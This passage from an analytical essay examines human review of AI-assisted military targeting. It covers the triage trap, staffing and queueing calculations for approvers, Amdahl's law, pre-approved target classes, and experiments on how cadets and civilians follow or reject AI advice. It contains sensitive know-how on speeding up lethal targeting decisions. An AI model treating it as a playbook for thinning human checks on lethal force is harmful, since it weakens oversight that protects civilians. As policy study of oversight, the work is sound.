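Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, thinks this is where the danger lies. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes a commander whose screen shows one highlighted building while the aircraft have minutes of fuel left. The commander can approve or refuse that building, but cannot consider the building the software ranked lower or the explanation it discarded. Talbert distinguishes this triage trap, in which the alternatives never appear, from automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives but wrongly prefer the machine's advice.

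This is a serious problem for the rival argument, which relies on a slow, careful decision at the end to make up for fast preparation. A reviewer may be able to tell from pictures that the forty vehicles are buses, but cannot notice that the software passed over a second yard of missile launchers or left out a report of families living behind the fence. The force misses a better target because of the first omission, and people may die because of the second. The reviewer would not discover either omission by studying the folder for longer.

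People made this kind of error before AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA said it had labelled a map wrongly, as Manson recalls in her interview with Mosley. An approver relying on that map could have studied the target for a week and still missed the error. She also describes a vehicle in Ukraine that looked like an ordinary truck from the information the Ukrainians had. American staff told them to trust the Americans and hit it, and it turned out to be a mobile missile launcher. If the Americans had been wrong, the Ukrainians' approval would not have prevented the mistake.

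Talbert's evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites the reports about Lavender, which he calls politically contested, and the American Patriot missile crews who helped to shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. He concedes that the crews could see the contrary signs and misjudged them, which makes this a case of automation bias. His best example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. A man left a hotel by a side exit with his head down, and the AI system watching the cameras gave that feed a low priority. When another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. This is a single anecdote, and the analyst found the man because there was a second sensor and someone was free to review the footage.

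Even before AI, staffs never showed commanders most of the battlefield, if only because they ran out of time. CSIS reports that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes a team of five who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. A commander with Maven may see more options than one in 2003 did. But copies of one model, unlike tired analysts, tend to miss the same thing everywhere, and an enemy can learn what that is. Talbert points to Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery reportedly drew strikes away from real weapons and one side lost about half its force, although he admits that the public details are limited.

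### Moving the checks earlier

If errors enter during target development, a force can put people there to look for them. Talbert wants doctrine to require the software to show competing explanations, alternative targets and its own uncertainty, even when this takes longer. He would hide the model's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, so that the score does not influence it. He also wants challenging a target to be as easy as accepting one, since people who need five clicks to question a target and one to approve it will mostly approve. He further proposes that the person who authorises the strike be someone other than the one who found the target, and first state in one sentence why the target qualifies.

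He admits that such measures need more staff and add delay, but he puts no numbers on them. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts check a thousand detections a day and spend five minutes on each. That takes 83 hours, or seven people on twelve-hour shifts. If they must also weigh two rival explanations for each detection, at five minutes apiece, the total rises to 250 hours and 21 people. Fourteen more trained analysts would be a heavy burden for a small unit in the field but a modest one for a headquarters that used to need thousands. If the 18th Airborne Corps tripled its cell to sixty, it would still have only 3 percent of the 2003 cell's staff.

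Commanders may not want to use the savings for early checks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see how quickly the software moves information may underestimate how many people and how much time the judgements still need. They also expect staff to cross-check less because staff will assume the system has already done it. These habits would make early checks worthwhile, but they could also keep a force from ever introducing them.

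Software could do some of the checking. Officials have told Manson that their chatbots test an answer before giving it by arguing the other side and checking for a bias towards escalation. She has not seen this work, and military users have complained to her that chatbots reported attacks that never happened. A program that tests its answer against the same wrong map will get the same wrong result. Comparing a target with a separate source is more promising, and Manson suggests one as ordinary as Google Maps. Analysts could also review a random sample of what the software discarded. This would give commanders some idea of how much they are not seeing, without delaying any strike.

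Early checks take only staff time if the target stays put. But when the target window is short, the ten minutes spent on rival explanations reduce the time left for approval, and the commander gains time only if the early check shortens the approval check. It might, because an approver who receives two explanations that staff have already weighed has less to work out.

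## How much a review step slows strikes, and how to reduce the cost

Even an approver with a good file needs time to read it. Adding approvers raises the rate of strikes but does little to shorten the delay before each one, so the military value lost to careful review depends mostly on how many targets are fleeting and how long they stay in place. Armies publish very little about how long approvals take, so estimates have to assume those times.

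### How many reviewers a force needs

A targeting officer told Katrina Manson that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. This is one officer's estimate, and signing off probably means accepting what the software has found, which is part of target development, rather than approving a strike. Forty-five seconds may also be too short to count as checking a target.

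Suppose instead that a careful review takes ten minutes. Reviewing a thousand targets then takes about 167 hours of work. If the targets are spread over a day, that requires seven reviewers on duty at all times, or fourteen people on twelve-hour shifts. If they all came in one hour, the pace the Army has set as its goal for decisions, the force would need about 167 reviewers at once and about 333 people to cover two shifts.

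Actual wars have mostly run well below that pace. Kraus notes that the 18th Airborne Corps passed Ukraine 70 targets on some days in 2022. One person could review that many in under twelve hours, and two reviewers working at a time could have handled the record day of 267. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports that the Trump administration counted 11,000 targets struck by the war's 32nd day. That averages about 340 a day, which would occupy three reviewers at a time.

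RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) mentions a European general who hopes to identify 3,000 targets a day, which would take 21 reviewers at ten minutes per target. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added language models and 5,000 afterwards, which would take 35 reviewers at the same pace. Both figures probably overstate the approval workload, since many objects that software identifies are never nominated as targets.

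Reviewers also spend time on the targets they reject. If they reject half of all nominations, a force that wants 1,000 strikes a day has to review 2,000 nominations and needs fourteen reviewers on duty instead of seven. Poor nominations therefore increase staffing needs as well as reducing accuracy. If the software nominates fewer bad targets, the same reviewers can approve more strikes without rushing.

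All this assumes that the reviewers have the authority to approve strikes. Early in the war in Afghanistan, the four-star general in charge of US Central Command had to approve every bomb, according to David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations there (quoted in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). A general who gave each target ten minutes and did nothing else for twelve hours would clear 72 a day. Delegating approval can raise that limit far more than software can. RUSI's researchers therefore want commanders to train for decentralised decisions. But delegated decisions are made without the senior commander's view of the whole war, and lower-ranking approvers may apply the same rules differently.

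With seven reviewers on each shift, a thousand ten-minute reviews a day would fill 99 percent of their time, so they would never quite catch up after a busy spell. A. K. Erlang, a Danish mathematician, worked out the standard formula for this problem to decide how many lines a telephone exchange needed. If nominations arrive at random moments and reviews average ten minutes but vary a good deal, the average wait before a review starts is nearly three hours with seven reviewers, about six minutes with eight, and under two minutes with nine. Real nominations bunch together more than random ones, because a satellite pass can produce dozens at once, so a prudent commander would add a few more reviewers.

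### When the target may leave

Even with no queue, the review takes ten minutes. Suppose preparing a target used to take 60 minutes and AI has cut this to five. The total time, including review, falls from 70 minutes to 15. Removing the review would cut it to five.

The effect of those ten minutes depends on how long the target stays in place. Assume that a mobile launcher stays for 20 minutes on average and is equally likely to leave in any given minute, however long it has already been there. Under this exponential model, the chance that the launcher is still there after *t* minutes is *e* to the power of −*t*/20. That chance is 3 percent after the 70 minutes the old process takes, 47 percent after 15 minutes using AI with review, and 78 percent after five minutes using AI without review. AI with review therefore adds 44 percentage points to the old figure, compared with 75 without review,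 and so keeps about 59 percent of the gain.

For this kind of target, then, a ten-minute review causes a substantial loss. Out of every 100 launchers, the force misses 31 that it might have caught without review, though it still catches 47, up from three under the old process. Adding ten minutes for the weapon's flight lowers the chances of a catch to about 2 percent under the old process, 29 percent with review and 47 percent without it, but the share of the gain that remains after review stays the same.

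The next table gives the result for other reviews and targets. Each entry is the share of targets in place at the start of a review that are still there when it ends.

| Length of review | Average stay of 5 minutes | Average stay of 20 minutes | Average stay of 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 86% | 96% | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 14% | 61% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | under 1% | 22% | 78% |

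Review does not delay a strike on a building as long as the approver finishes before the aircraft is due. A ten-minute review takes up about a quarter of one percent of the 72-hour cycle for planned air strikes, and staff can do it while others schedule tankers.

Few real figures exist to compare with the assumed ones. Manson told Democracy Now! that the Ukrainians once hit a Russian mobile launcher 18 minutes after American staff had identified it. Under the 20-minute assumption, a strike that takes 18 minutes arrives in time about 40% of the time, and ten more minutes of review would reduce that to about 25%. But people are more likely to retell successful strikes than missed ones, so this example is weak evidence of how long launchers usually stay.

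Real crews also leave at more predictable times than crews in the model. If crews drill to leave after exactly twelve minutes, a ten-minute review that delays the strike from five minutes to fifteen loses every launcher. If packing up takes them half an hour, the same review loses none. An intelligence officer who knows the enemy's habits can therefore tell the commander how long a review can take before the launchers leave, which is more useful than a general rule about speed.

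The mix of targets matters at least as much. If 100 of a day's 1,000 targets are fleeting launchers and the rest are buildings, review would cut the number a force could strike by 3 percent, from about 978 to 947. If 600 are launchers, the cut would be 21 percent, from about 867 to 683. Whether either loss is acceptable depends on how many mistakes the reviewers stop.

### Amdahl's law

These sums follow a general rule from computing. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part used to take. If the part took a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. In the example, preparation took 60 of the 70 minutes and became twelve times faster, which made the whole process about 4.7 times faster. Even if preparation took no time,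 the process would be only seven times faster, because the ten minutes of review would remain.

Those who want faster approval are right to cite this rule, because once AI has done its work, review takes ten of the remaining fifteen minutes, and any large further gain has to come from there. But the speedup ratio can mislead. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the 18th Airborne Corps's deputy commander said that in a 2020 exercise, with an inflatable tank as the target, the corps needed 743 minutes to pass the target digitally to the unit that would strike it. By 2024 the same step took under a minute. Adding an assumed ten-minute review to both times shrinks the improvement from more than 700-fold to about 68-fold. The corps still saves the same twelve hours, and whether a tank has moved before the strike depends on the elapsed time,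 not the ratio.

### Ways to arrange the review

A force that wants to keep its reviewers can choose how to use their time. The table below is based on 1,000 nominations a day, 100 of them for fleeting targets, and a ten-minute review unless otherwise noted.

| Arrangement | Hours of review a day | Review delay for a fleeting target | What the force gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reviewers, one check each | 167 | 10 minutes, plus a queue that can reach hours | Targets that leave in the meantime |
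| Nine reviewers, one check each | 167 | About 12 minutes | Two more trained people on every shift |
| A second reviewer after the first | Up to 333 | 20 minutes | Staff and time |
| A second reviewer alongside the first | 333 | 10 minutes | Work on files that a colleague rejects |
| Advance approval of the fleeting class | 150 | None | Judgement of the individual target |
| Seven reviewers, fleeting targets first | 167 | Under 12 minutes | Hours of waiting for fixed targets |
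| Two minutes for 70 percent, twenty for the rest | 123 | 2 or 20 minutes | Protection when software is confidently wrong |
| Five seconds for every target | 1.4 | 5 seconds | Nearly all scrutiny |

Adding reviewers is the simplest of these options, but the military has to find them. *The Machine Staff*, an essay in the online national security journal War on the Rocks, proposes using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while leaving largely intact the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. Some of the analysts whom software replaces could then learn to review targets. The essay also favors small staffs because they can scatter and give off fewer signals for an enemy to detect. A staff with hundreds of extra reviewers near the front would lose these advantages. The reviewers could work thousands of miles to the rear, but the enemy could then cut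 them off by jamming the link.

Running checks at the same time shortens the delay but takes more staff time. Suppose one reviewer confirms what the target is and a second examines the imagery separately, each taking 10 minutes. If they work one after the other, a fleeting target waits 20 minutes, and on the earlier assumption only 37 percent are still there. If they work side by side, 61 percent are. But when the first reviewer rejects 30 percent of 1,000 daily nominations, a second who waits for the result has 300 fewer files to read, which saves 50 hours a day. Reviewers who work simultaneously also can't follow up one another's doubts. In the campaign against Islamic State, at least seven bodies handled each target in turn, so the time saved would have outweighed these drawbacks.

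A review can also overlap with the flight. If an aircraft needs ten minutes to reach the vehicle park, the crew can set off as soon as staff have located the trucks, and the approver can decide while they are in the air. The crew must still wait for approval before releasing a weapon, but a ten-minute review then adds no delay. Some crews will fly towards targets that reviewers then reject, and each of those flights is dangerous over a defended country. The method also doesn't work for rockets that can't be recalled after launch.

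### Deciding before the target appears

Advance approval removes the wait for a commander's decision. A commander can approve a whole class of targets before staff find any of them, such as every fuel convoy that stops in the vehicle yard that day. When a convoy arrives, the only human step left before the strike is for an analyst to confirm the label.

The most sweeping version Manson describes on Bateman and Manson's podcast concerns a war at sea. Commanders declare a section of ocean hostile, give commercial ships and small boats time to leave, and treat whatever remains as the enemy. An algorithm then only has to detect that something is there, not identify the ship. Manson says others have made this argument to her, and adds that a force doing this has to be very careful not to hit its own vessels. A fishing crew whose radio has failed would be in the same danger.

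Commanders who approve a class of targets in advance can't judge individual cases they didn't foresee. They can reduce this risk by limiting the approval, for example to launchers outside towns for the next six hours. But a narrow approval covers fewer targets, and someone still has to confirm that each one meets the conditions. If that check takes ten minutes, it brings back the delay that approving a class was meant to avoid.

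### Sorting targets and varying the review

Reviewing fleeting targets first greatly shortens their wait without adding staff or shortening reviews. In the earlier example with seven overworked reviewers, the average wait was heading for three hours. If the reviewers always open the files on fleeting targets first, the same queueing formula shows those 100 targets waiting about a minute and a half before a review starts. The 900 fixed targets wait a little over three hours, which hardly matters for a target such as a depot.

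Reviewing mobile targets first depends on guessing correctly which targets will move, and a launcher mistaken for a shed goes to the back of the queue. Files on fleeting targets also tend to contain little information, so reviewers handle the hardest cases first and in a hurry. Review of a building can wait, but its surroundings change, and a street that was empty when the approver looked may be full of people four hours later. The deferred review, or at least a last check of the surroundings, therefore has to happen shortly before the strike.

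Another way to save time is to check doubtful targets more closely than clear ones. *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, 2022) proposes software that does this automatically. It uses the algorithm's confidence at each stage of targeting and the commander's current tolerance for risk to set which stages AI may handle and which need explicit human verification. The software relies on fuzzy logic, which works with degrees such as "fairly confident" instead of sharp cut-offs. Only people verify and authorise the final fire mission, so most of the time saved in this design comes before approval.

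A commander could extend the idea to approval itself. If 70 percent of targets get two minutes and the other 30 percent get twenty, the average is 7.4 minutes, and the hardest cases get twice as much attention as before. The weakness is that the short reviews go to the targets the software is most confident about. If it is right about 95 percent of those 700, the 35 wrong ones get two minutes each.

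Whether 95 percent is realistic depends on where the software was trained. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opens with a fictional naval officer who reads a confidence score of 94 percent and has no time to ask what the other six percent contains. A longer paper from the same group warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong answers in another. Maven's trouble with tanks in snow is the kind of case to worry about. A force can check for this by giving a random sample of the confident cases the full twenty-minute review. Sampling one in ten would add 18 minutes to each of 70 targets a day, or 21 hours of work.

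The commander's risk tolerance is also adjustable, and someone under pressure can raise it until nearly every target gets two minutes of review. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that an attacker who deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

### Software that searches for civilians

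Software can also take over some of the searching that reviewers do now. Palantir engineers have demonstrated a tool, the Collateral Concern Check, that looks for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places within a set distance of a proposed target. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it always searches the no-strike list and that commanders can add other sources. A related tool can scan documents, videos and social media posts for signs of people passing through the area, and staff can confirm or reject what it finds. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes an Australian product, Athena AI, that reduces the operator's mental workload by identifying people and objects that forces may not attack.

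If these tools work, they improve the rate even when the final review still takes ten minutes, because they can stop bad nominations before a person opens the file. In the case where reviewers reject half of 2,000 nominations, if software first catches 800 of the 1,000 bad ones, reviewers have 1,200 files left to check and the number on duty falls from fourteen to nine.

Better data could also shorten some much longer delays. Deptula says planners told him in 2015 that approval for a strike in Syria could take more than 45 days. He blames a rule that barred strikes on some targets unless staff were completely certain that no civilians would be harmed. Cutting ten minutes from the final review would not have helped, because staff were waiting for evidence that met this standard. Better data on who is in a building might produce that evidence sooner, or it might show that civilians are inside.

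A force risks assuming a building is empty because a search found nothing. Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the no-strike list can be out of date. The user chooses the radius, the data and the number of checks, and a small radius will find fewer schools. Phone records miss people whose phones are off. More data can also lengthen the review, because someone has to decide whether a two-day-old video of children playing near the yard is still relevant. A cautious approver would treat a warning from this software as a reason to stop, and the lack of one as very weak evidence that no civilians are at risk.

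### A five-second minimum

Most of these arrangements try to reduce the delay a review causes. A legal minimum would keep the review from being cut to nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack that a person authorises. Commanders could waive the minimum for operational need, with notice to Congress, and defences against incoming rockets and shells would be exempt because there is no time to wait.

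The five-second figure comes from a range with a minimum of about three seconds and a maximum of about ten. Research on drivers taking back control of automated cars found that people can't form even a basic picture of their situation in less than about three seconds. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. The group puts the maximum at around ten seconds because a study of combat identification found that position reports delayed by that long made soldiers noticeably worse at telling friend from foe.

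The upper mark has weaker support than the lower one. Soldiers who receive a position ten seconds late have old information, whereas an approver who thinks for ten seconds can watch a live picture throughout. The identification study is therefore good evidence against relying on stale data but poor evidence against longer reviews. The driving research is also limited, since a road scene is simpler than a target file that draws on months of intercepted calls.

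The group calls the five seconds necessary but far from sufficient, because operators also need training, displays that explain the recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. Its main example is the British Tornado jet that an American Patriot battery shot down in 2003, when the operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The group does not claim its rule would have saved the aircraft. It also concedes that if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed, even five seconds will be a disadvantage.

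In AI target generation, by contrast, the five-second minimum causes almost no delay. For 1,000 targets it adds up to 83 minutes of work a day, and a launcher that stays in place for 20 minutes on average leaves during those five seconds in about one case in 240. But the minimum would not change how staff work if officers already spend 45 seconds on each target, which is nine times as long. The group designed it for weapons that would otherwise fire without a human decision, and there it would matter. The group also quotes the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, who thinks that in many cases a person can keep authorising targets "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay".

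A longer minimum for target approvals, such as the ten minutes assumed above, would make approvers take more time. But an approver with nothing to check may simply wait, which would delay the strike by the full ten minutes and add very little scrutiny. A minimum makes most sense for targets with long windows, where the delay loses no strikes, together with occasional tests of whether approvers notice a planted mistake.

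### Redesigning the review around AI

Another 2026 essay in War on the Rocks proposes redesigning oversight, which goes further than rearranging the existing checks. Its author argues that Western forces can't use AI targeting at full speed under their present model of oversight, and that they should redesign it rather than drop it. In the author's view, governments should agree on which judgements stay human now, before the systems are fully in place, and use the same technology to improve the checks.

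The case for a new model of oversight rests partly on how little time approvers would have. Many accounts say the Iran war began with a thousand strikes in 24 hours, which would leave about 86 seconds per decision if one person decided every case in turn. Seven people working in parallel would have about ten minutes for each decision, and staff can approve planned targets days before a war starts. A single approver can't keep up with that pace, which is a good reason to delegate but a weaker reason to adopt a new model of oversight.

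The essay's better argument is about what approvers have to decide. In British doctrine, a legal adviser asks whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser asks whether it is wise. The essay gives the hypothetical case of a commander responsible for many coalition deaths, who is in a compound near a site of great cultural importance and is also talking to people exploring a ceasefire. A strike would be lawful but would probably end the talks, and the approvers must decide before he leaves. A minimum review time or a queueing rule would not settle this case, because the approver needs to know about the talks, and the people who know may work in another ministry.

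The author suggests that software could help here by finding relevant precedents, warning when an ally would object, and explaining what an estimate of civilian harm implies. More ambitiously, it could act as a permanent red team (colleagues who argue the enemy's side or look for flaws in a plan) and test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic standards. The testing itself need not add delay, because it could run while staff are still preparing the target.

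Reading the objections does take time, and the author admits that questioning the machine "can consume precisely the time these systems save". The delay depends on how often the red team objects. Suppose each objection takes a reviewer ten minutes to weigh. If the red team objects to one target in five, the average review rises from ten minutes to twelve, and 1,000 targets a day need nine reviewers working at a time instead of seven. If it objects to every target, they need fourteen, and the reviewers would soon learn to dismiss the objections. The red team would also miss errors in data that it shares with the nominating software.

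The author expects all this to require more trust in the technology than governments are comfortable with, and sets the condition that systems stay auditable, which adds no time at the moment of decision. After an American strike killed civilians in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. Forces can learn from a mistake only if someone can reconstruct it this way. Software that records the data behind each nomination, the alternatives it discarded and the seconds the approver spent would let investigators do the same without delaying the strike.

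## What human review catches and what it wrongly rejects

Time spent on review has military value only if the reviewer improves the choice of targets. A reviewer can follow the software's advice when it is wrong and approve a bad target (automation bias), or reject its advice when it is right and lose a good one (algorithm aversion). The value of review depends on how often reviewers make each mistake, how often the software is right before review, and whether the force is short of weapons or short of targets.

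### Short of weapons or short of targets

In a hypothetical example, software nominates 1,000 targets in a day, 800 right and 200 wrong. Reviewers reject 60 percent of the wrong targets and mistakenly reject 10 percent of the right ones. This leaves 720 right targets and 80 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent. If the force has 500 weapons and every right target is worth the same, it strikes 450 right targets from the reviewed list, compared with 400 from the unreviewed one.

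If the software nominates only 300 targets that day, 240 of them correct, the force has enough weapons to strike them all, so it doesn't need a shorter list. Without review, it makes 240 good strikes. The same reviewers, with the same accuracy, approve 216 of the correct targets, so the force loses 24 good strikes. The table adds two cases in between, and every case assumes 500 weapons.

| Nominations | Strikes without review | Strikes after review |
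|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 good, 100 wrong | 450 good, 50 wrong |
| 600 | 400 good, 100 wrong | 432 good, 48 wrong |
| 500 | 400 good, 100 wrong | 360 good, 40 wrong |
| 300 | 240 good, 60 wrong | 216 good, 24 wrong |

With 500 weapons and reviewers who approve 90% of right targets, review starts to increase the number of good strikes at about 556 nominations (500 divided by 0.9). Catching more wrong targets increases the gain on a busy day but does not change that threshold. This holds only if reviewers reject wrong targets at a higher rate than right ones. If the two rates are equal, review shortens the list without raising the share of right targets on it.

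Careful approval is easier to defend if AI target generation produces more nominations than a force can strike, as its supporters expect. Reviewers can then reject dozens of good targets and still increase the number of good strikes. The case against review is stronger when good targets are rare, as with mobile launchers that sensors find a few times a day.

Even on a quiet day, a commander might accept losing 24 good strikes to review, because it also prevents 36 wrong ones. The review is worth keeping if avoiding a wrong strike is worth more than two-thirds as much as making a good one. Wrong strikes can kill allied soldiers as well as civilians, and can lose a government the support of its partners. The review also leaves 60 weapons unused. If the force will run out of weapons before targets, those 60 could destroy about 54 right targets later in the war, more than twice the number lost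 to review. Commanders therefore need to judge scarcity over a whole campaign, which requires knowing their stocks. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a trade-press report, the Pentagon's AI chief said that the war with Iran had shown the need for a better view of the munitions inventory.

### How often the software is right

The example assumes that 80 percent of nominations are right, but the public figures on accuracy are old and measure something else. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that, a week into Maven's first combat trials, which began in the Middle East in late 2017, the algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy. By 2024, US military tests put Maven at about 60 percent and human analysts at about 84 percent, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes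 into hyperdrive*.

The tests may have used different objects, sensors and landscapes, so the software did not necessarily get worse between those dates. The 60 percent also does not mean that four in ten nominations were wrong, because the tests measured whether the software could identify objects, and analysts discard many bad identifications before they nominate anything.

No newer public comparison of this kind seems to exist. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey object that armed forces use such tools without transparent testing. They cite one recent Pentagon figure, from an Army exercise in which AI tools cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent. Nobody has independently verified it, and as they point out, saving time is different from improving accuracy. The 2024 figures are best treated as historical, since engineers have had two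 years to retrain the models.

A reviewer can be useful without being perfect. Suppose an analyst who is right 84 percent of the time checks 1,000 of Maven's identifications, of which 600 are right. The analyst passes 504 of the right ones and 64 of the 400 wrong ones, so about 89 percent of what passes is right, which is better than either the software or the analyst alone. But this calculation assumes that their errors are unrelated. If a blurred picture misleads both of them, the gain is smaller.

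Reviewers add less when the software is more accurate. If 950 of 1,000 nominations are right, the reviewers in the first example raise accuracy only from 95 to about 98 percent. With 500 weapons, that adds 14 good strikes, compared with 50 in the first example. If the reviewers also grow complacent and catch only a fifth of the errors, they add three. This is a good argument for lighter checks, provided someone has measured the software's accuracy where the force is fighting.

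A high score for recognising objects would not show that a target is legitimate either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid on the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim that the attack had harmed civilians.

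If Barakat is telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misidentified the men in it. A test like the one in 2024 would have counted the detection as a success. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to ask who the men were, which the label on the vehicle could not show.

### What cadets did with good and bad advice

The best evidence on how soldiers treat a machine's advice comes from the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public who had attended university and were no older than 25. Both the test and the 702 civilians come from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

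Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wingtips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had 10 or 7 seconds for each decision. In most rounds, after answering, the person received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. The person could then keep the first answer or change it.

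Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and rejected right advice in 44.4 percent. For civilians, the figures were 9.0 percent and 45.1 percent. On these numbers, soldiers are much more likely to reject right AI advice than to follow wrong advice, but the percentages depend on the denominator the researchers used.

The 3.9 percent is 20 rounds out of 516. The 516 appear to be all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, because 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and four of the nine versions of the test included AI advice, which should produce about 524. The advice was wrong in about half of the 516, or 258, and 20 out of 258 is about 8 percent. The study's statistical model, which uses only the rounds with wrong advice, predicts that cadets follow it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.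 These are the better figures for how often people follow wrong advice, and they still show cadets doing so less than half as often as civilians.

The figure for rejected advice, 229 of the same 516 trials or 44.4 percent, has a bigger problem. A trial seems to count as a rejection whenever the AI was right and the cadet did not change the answer, even if the cadet's first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues say that they looked for advice that contradicted the first answer, but their totals are too large for that. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. Someone who took 44.4 percent as the rate at which reviewers reject good targets would conclude that a force with 500 weapons needs about 900 nominations before review is worthwhile. The true figure is probably much lower.

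A rough reconstruction suggests that cadets gave way to the AI far more often when it was right than when it was wrong, presumably because they could look at the aircraft again. Cadets were right in 77 percent of the practice rounds. If their first answers in the easier rounds were right equally often, then right advice contradicted about 59 first answers, and cadets changed about half of them. Wrong advice contradicted about 199 right answers, and cadets changed 20.

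The final answers can also be treated as a review of the AI's advice. On the same assumption, cadets rejected about 69 percent of the wrong advice and about 12 percent of the right advice, close to the 60 and 10 percent in the invented example. The practice rounds had clear pictures and no time limit, so the cadets' first answers were probably right less than 77 percent of the time. If they were right 65 percent of the time, cadets would have rejected 57 percent of the wrong advice and 24 percent of the right advice, which is still a useful review.

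The civilians were right in only 52 percent of practice rounds, barely better than chance. By the same calculation, they would have caught about 34 percent of the wrong advice and rejected about 38 percent of the right advice. If people like them reviewed the 1,000 nominations, they would discard more than a third of the good targets and leave accuracy slightly lower than before, because scepticism of machines does not help reviewers who cannot do the task unaided.

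It is harder to explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often. They knew more about AI than the civilians did. In the original experiment, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But the advice was right about half the time, so a changed answer could be an improvement. In the later study, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for whether participants were at West Point. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also volunteered for the test, earned a little course credit, and took it three years after the civilians did, when chatbots were in wide use.

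Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The matching civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. If officers respond to a tool's test record, commanders should give them an honest account of it, including the kinds of terrain where the tool does badly.

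The participants were students solving a simple picture puzzle, and they were not under fire. Someone reviewing a real target may be ten hours into a shift and have to weigh intercepted calls, old imagery and the risk to a family next door. The test also could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software never raised it, so Talbert's worry about buildings that a commander never sees remains untested.

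Rejecting correct advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

People may also distrust a machine for a good reason. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, quotes a participant who wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Rejecting the software's assessment of whether a strike justifies the danger to people nearby is algorithm aversion only if that question has a right answer.

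### When reviewers cannot check for themselves

People did much worse in an experiment that made them identify targets from memory. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played drone operators. In each of twelve rounds, they saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark. The player said whether it had been an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

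The robot's opinions were random, though the players did not know this. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. Players were more likely to change their minds if they had first identified an enemy than if they had first identified civilians, so the robot's disagreement was more likely to stop a strike than to prompt one.

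The players gave their own answer before they heard the robot, as the cadets did with their adviser. But a cadet could compare the wing with the guide again, while a player had only a fading memory to check against. Players also got no feedback on whether the robot had been right before, and the robot spoke and gestured like a person, which targeting software does not. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real military procedure, so their 58 percent is not an estimate of what officers do. It is good evidence that a person who cannot check a claim will often defer to its source, even when the decision is whether to kill.

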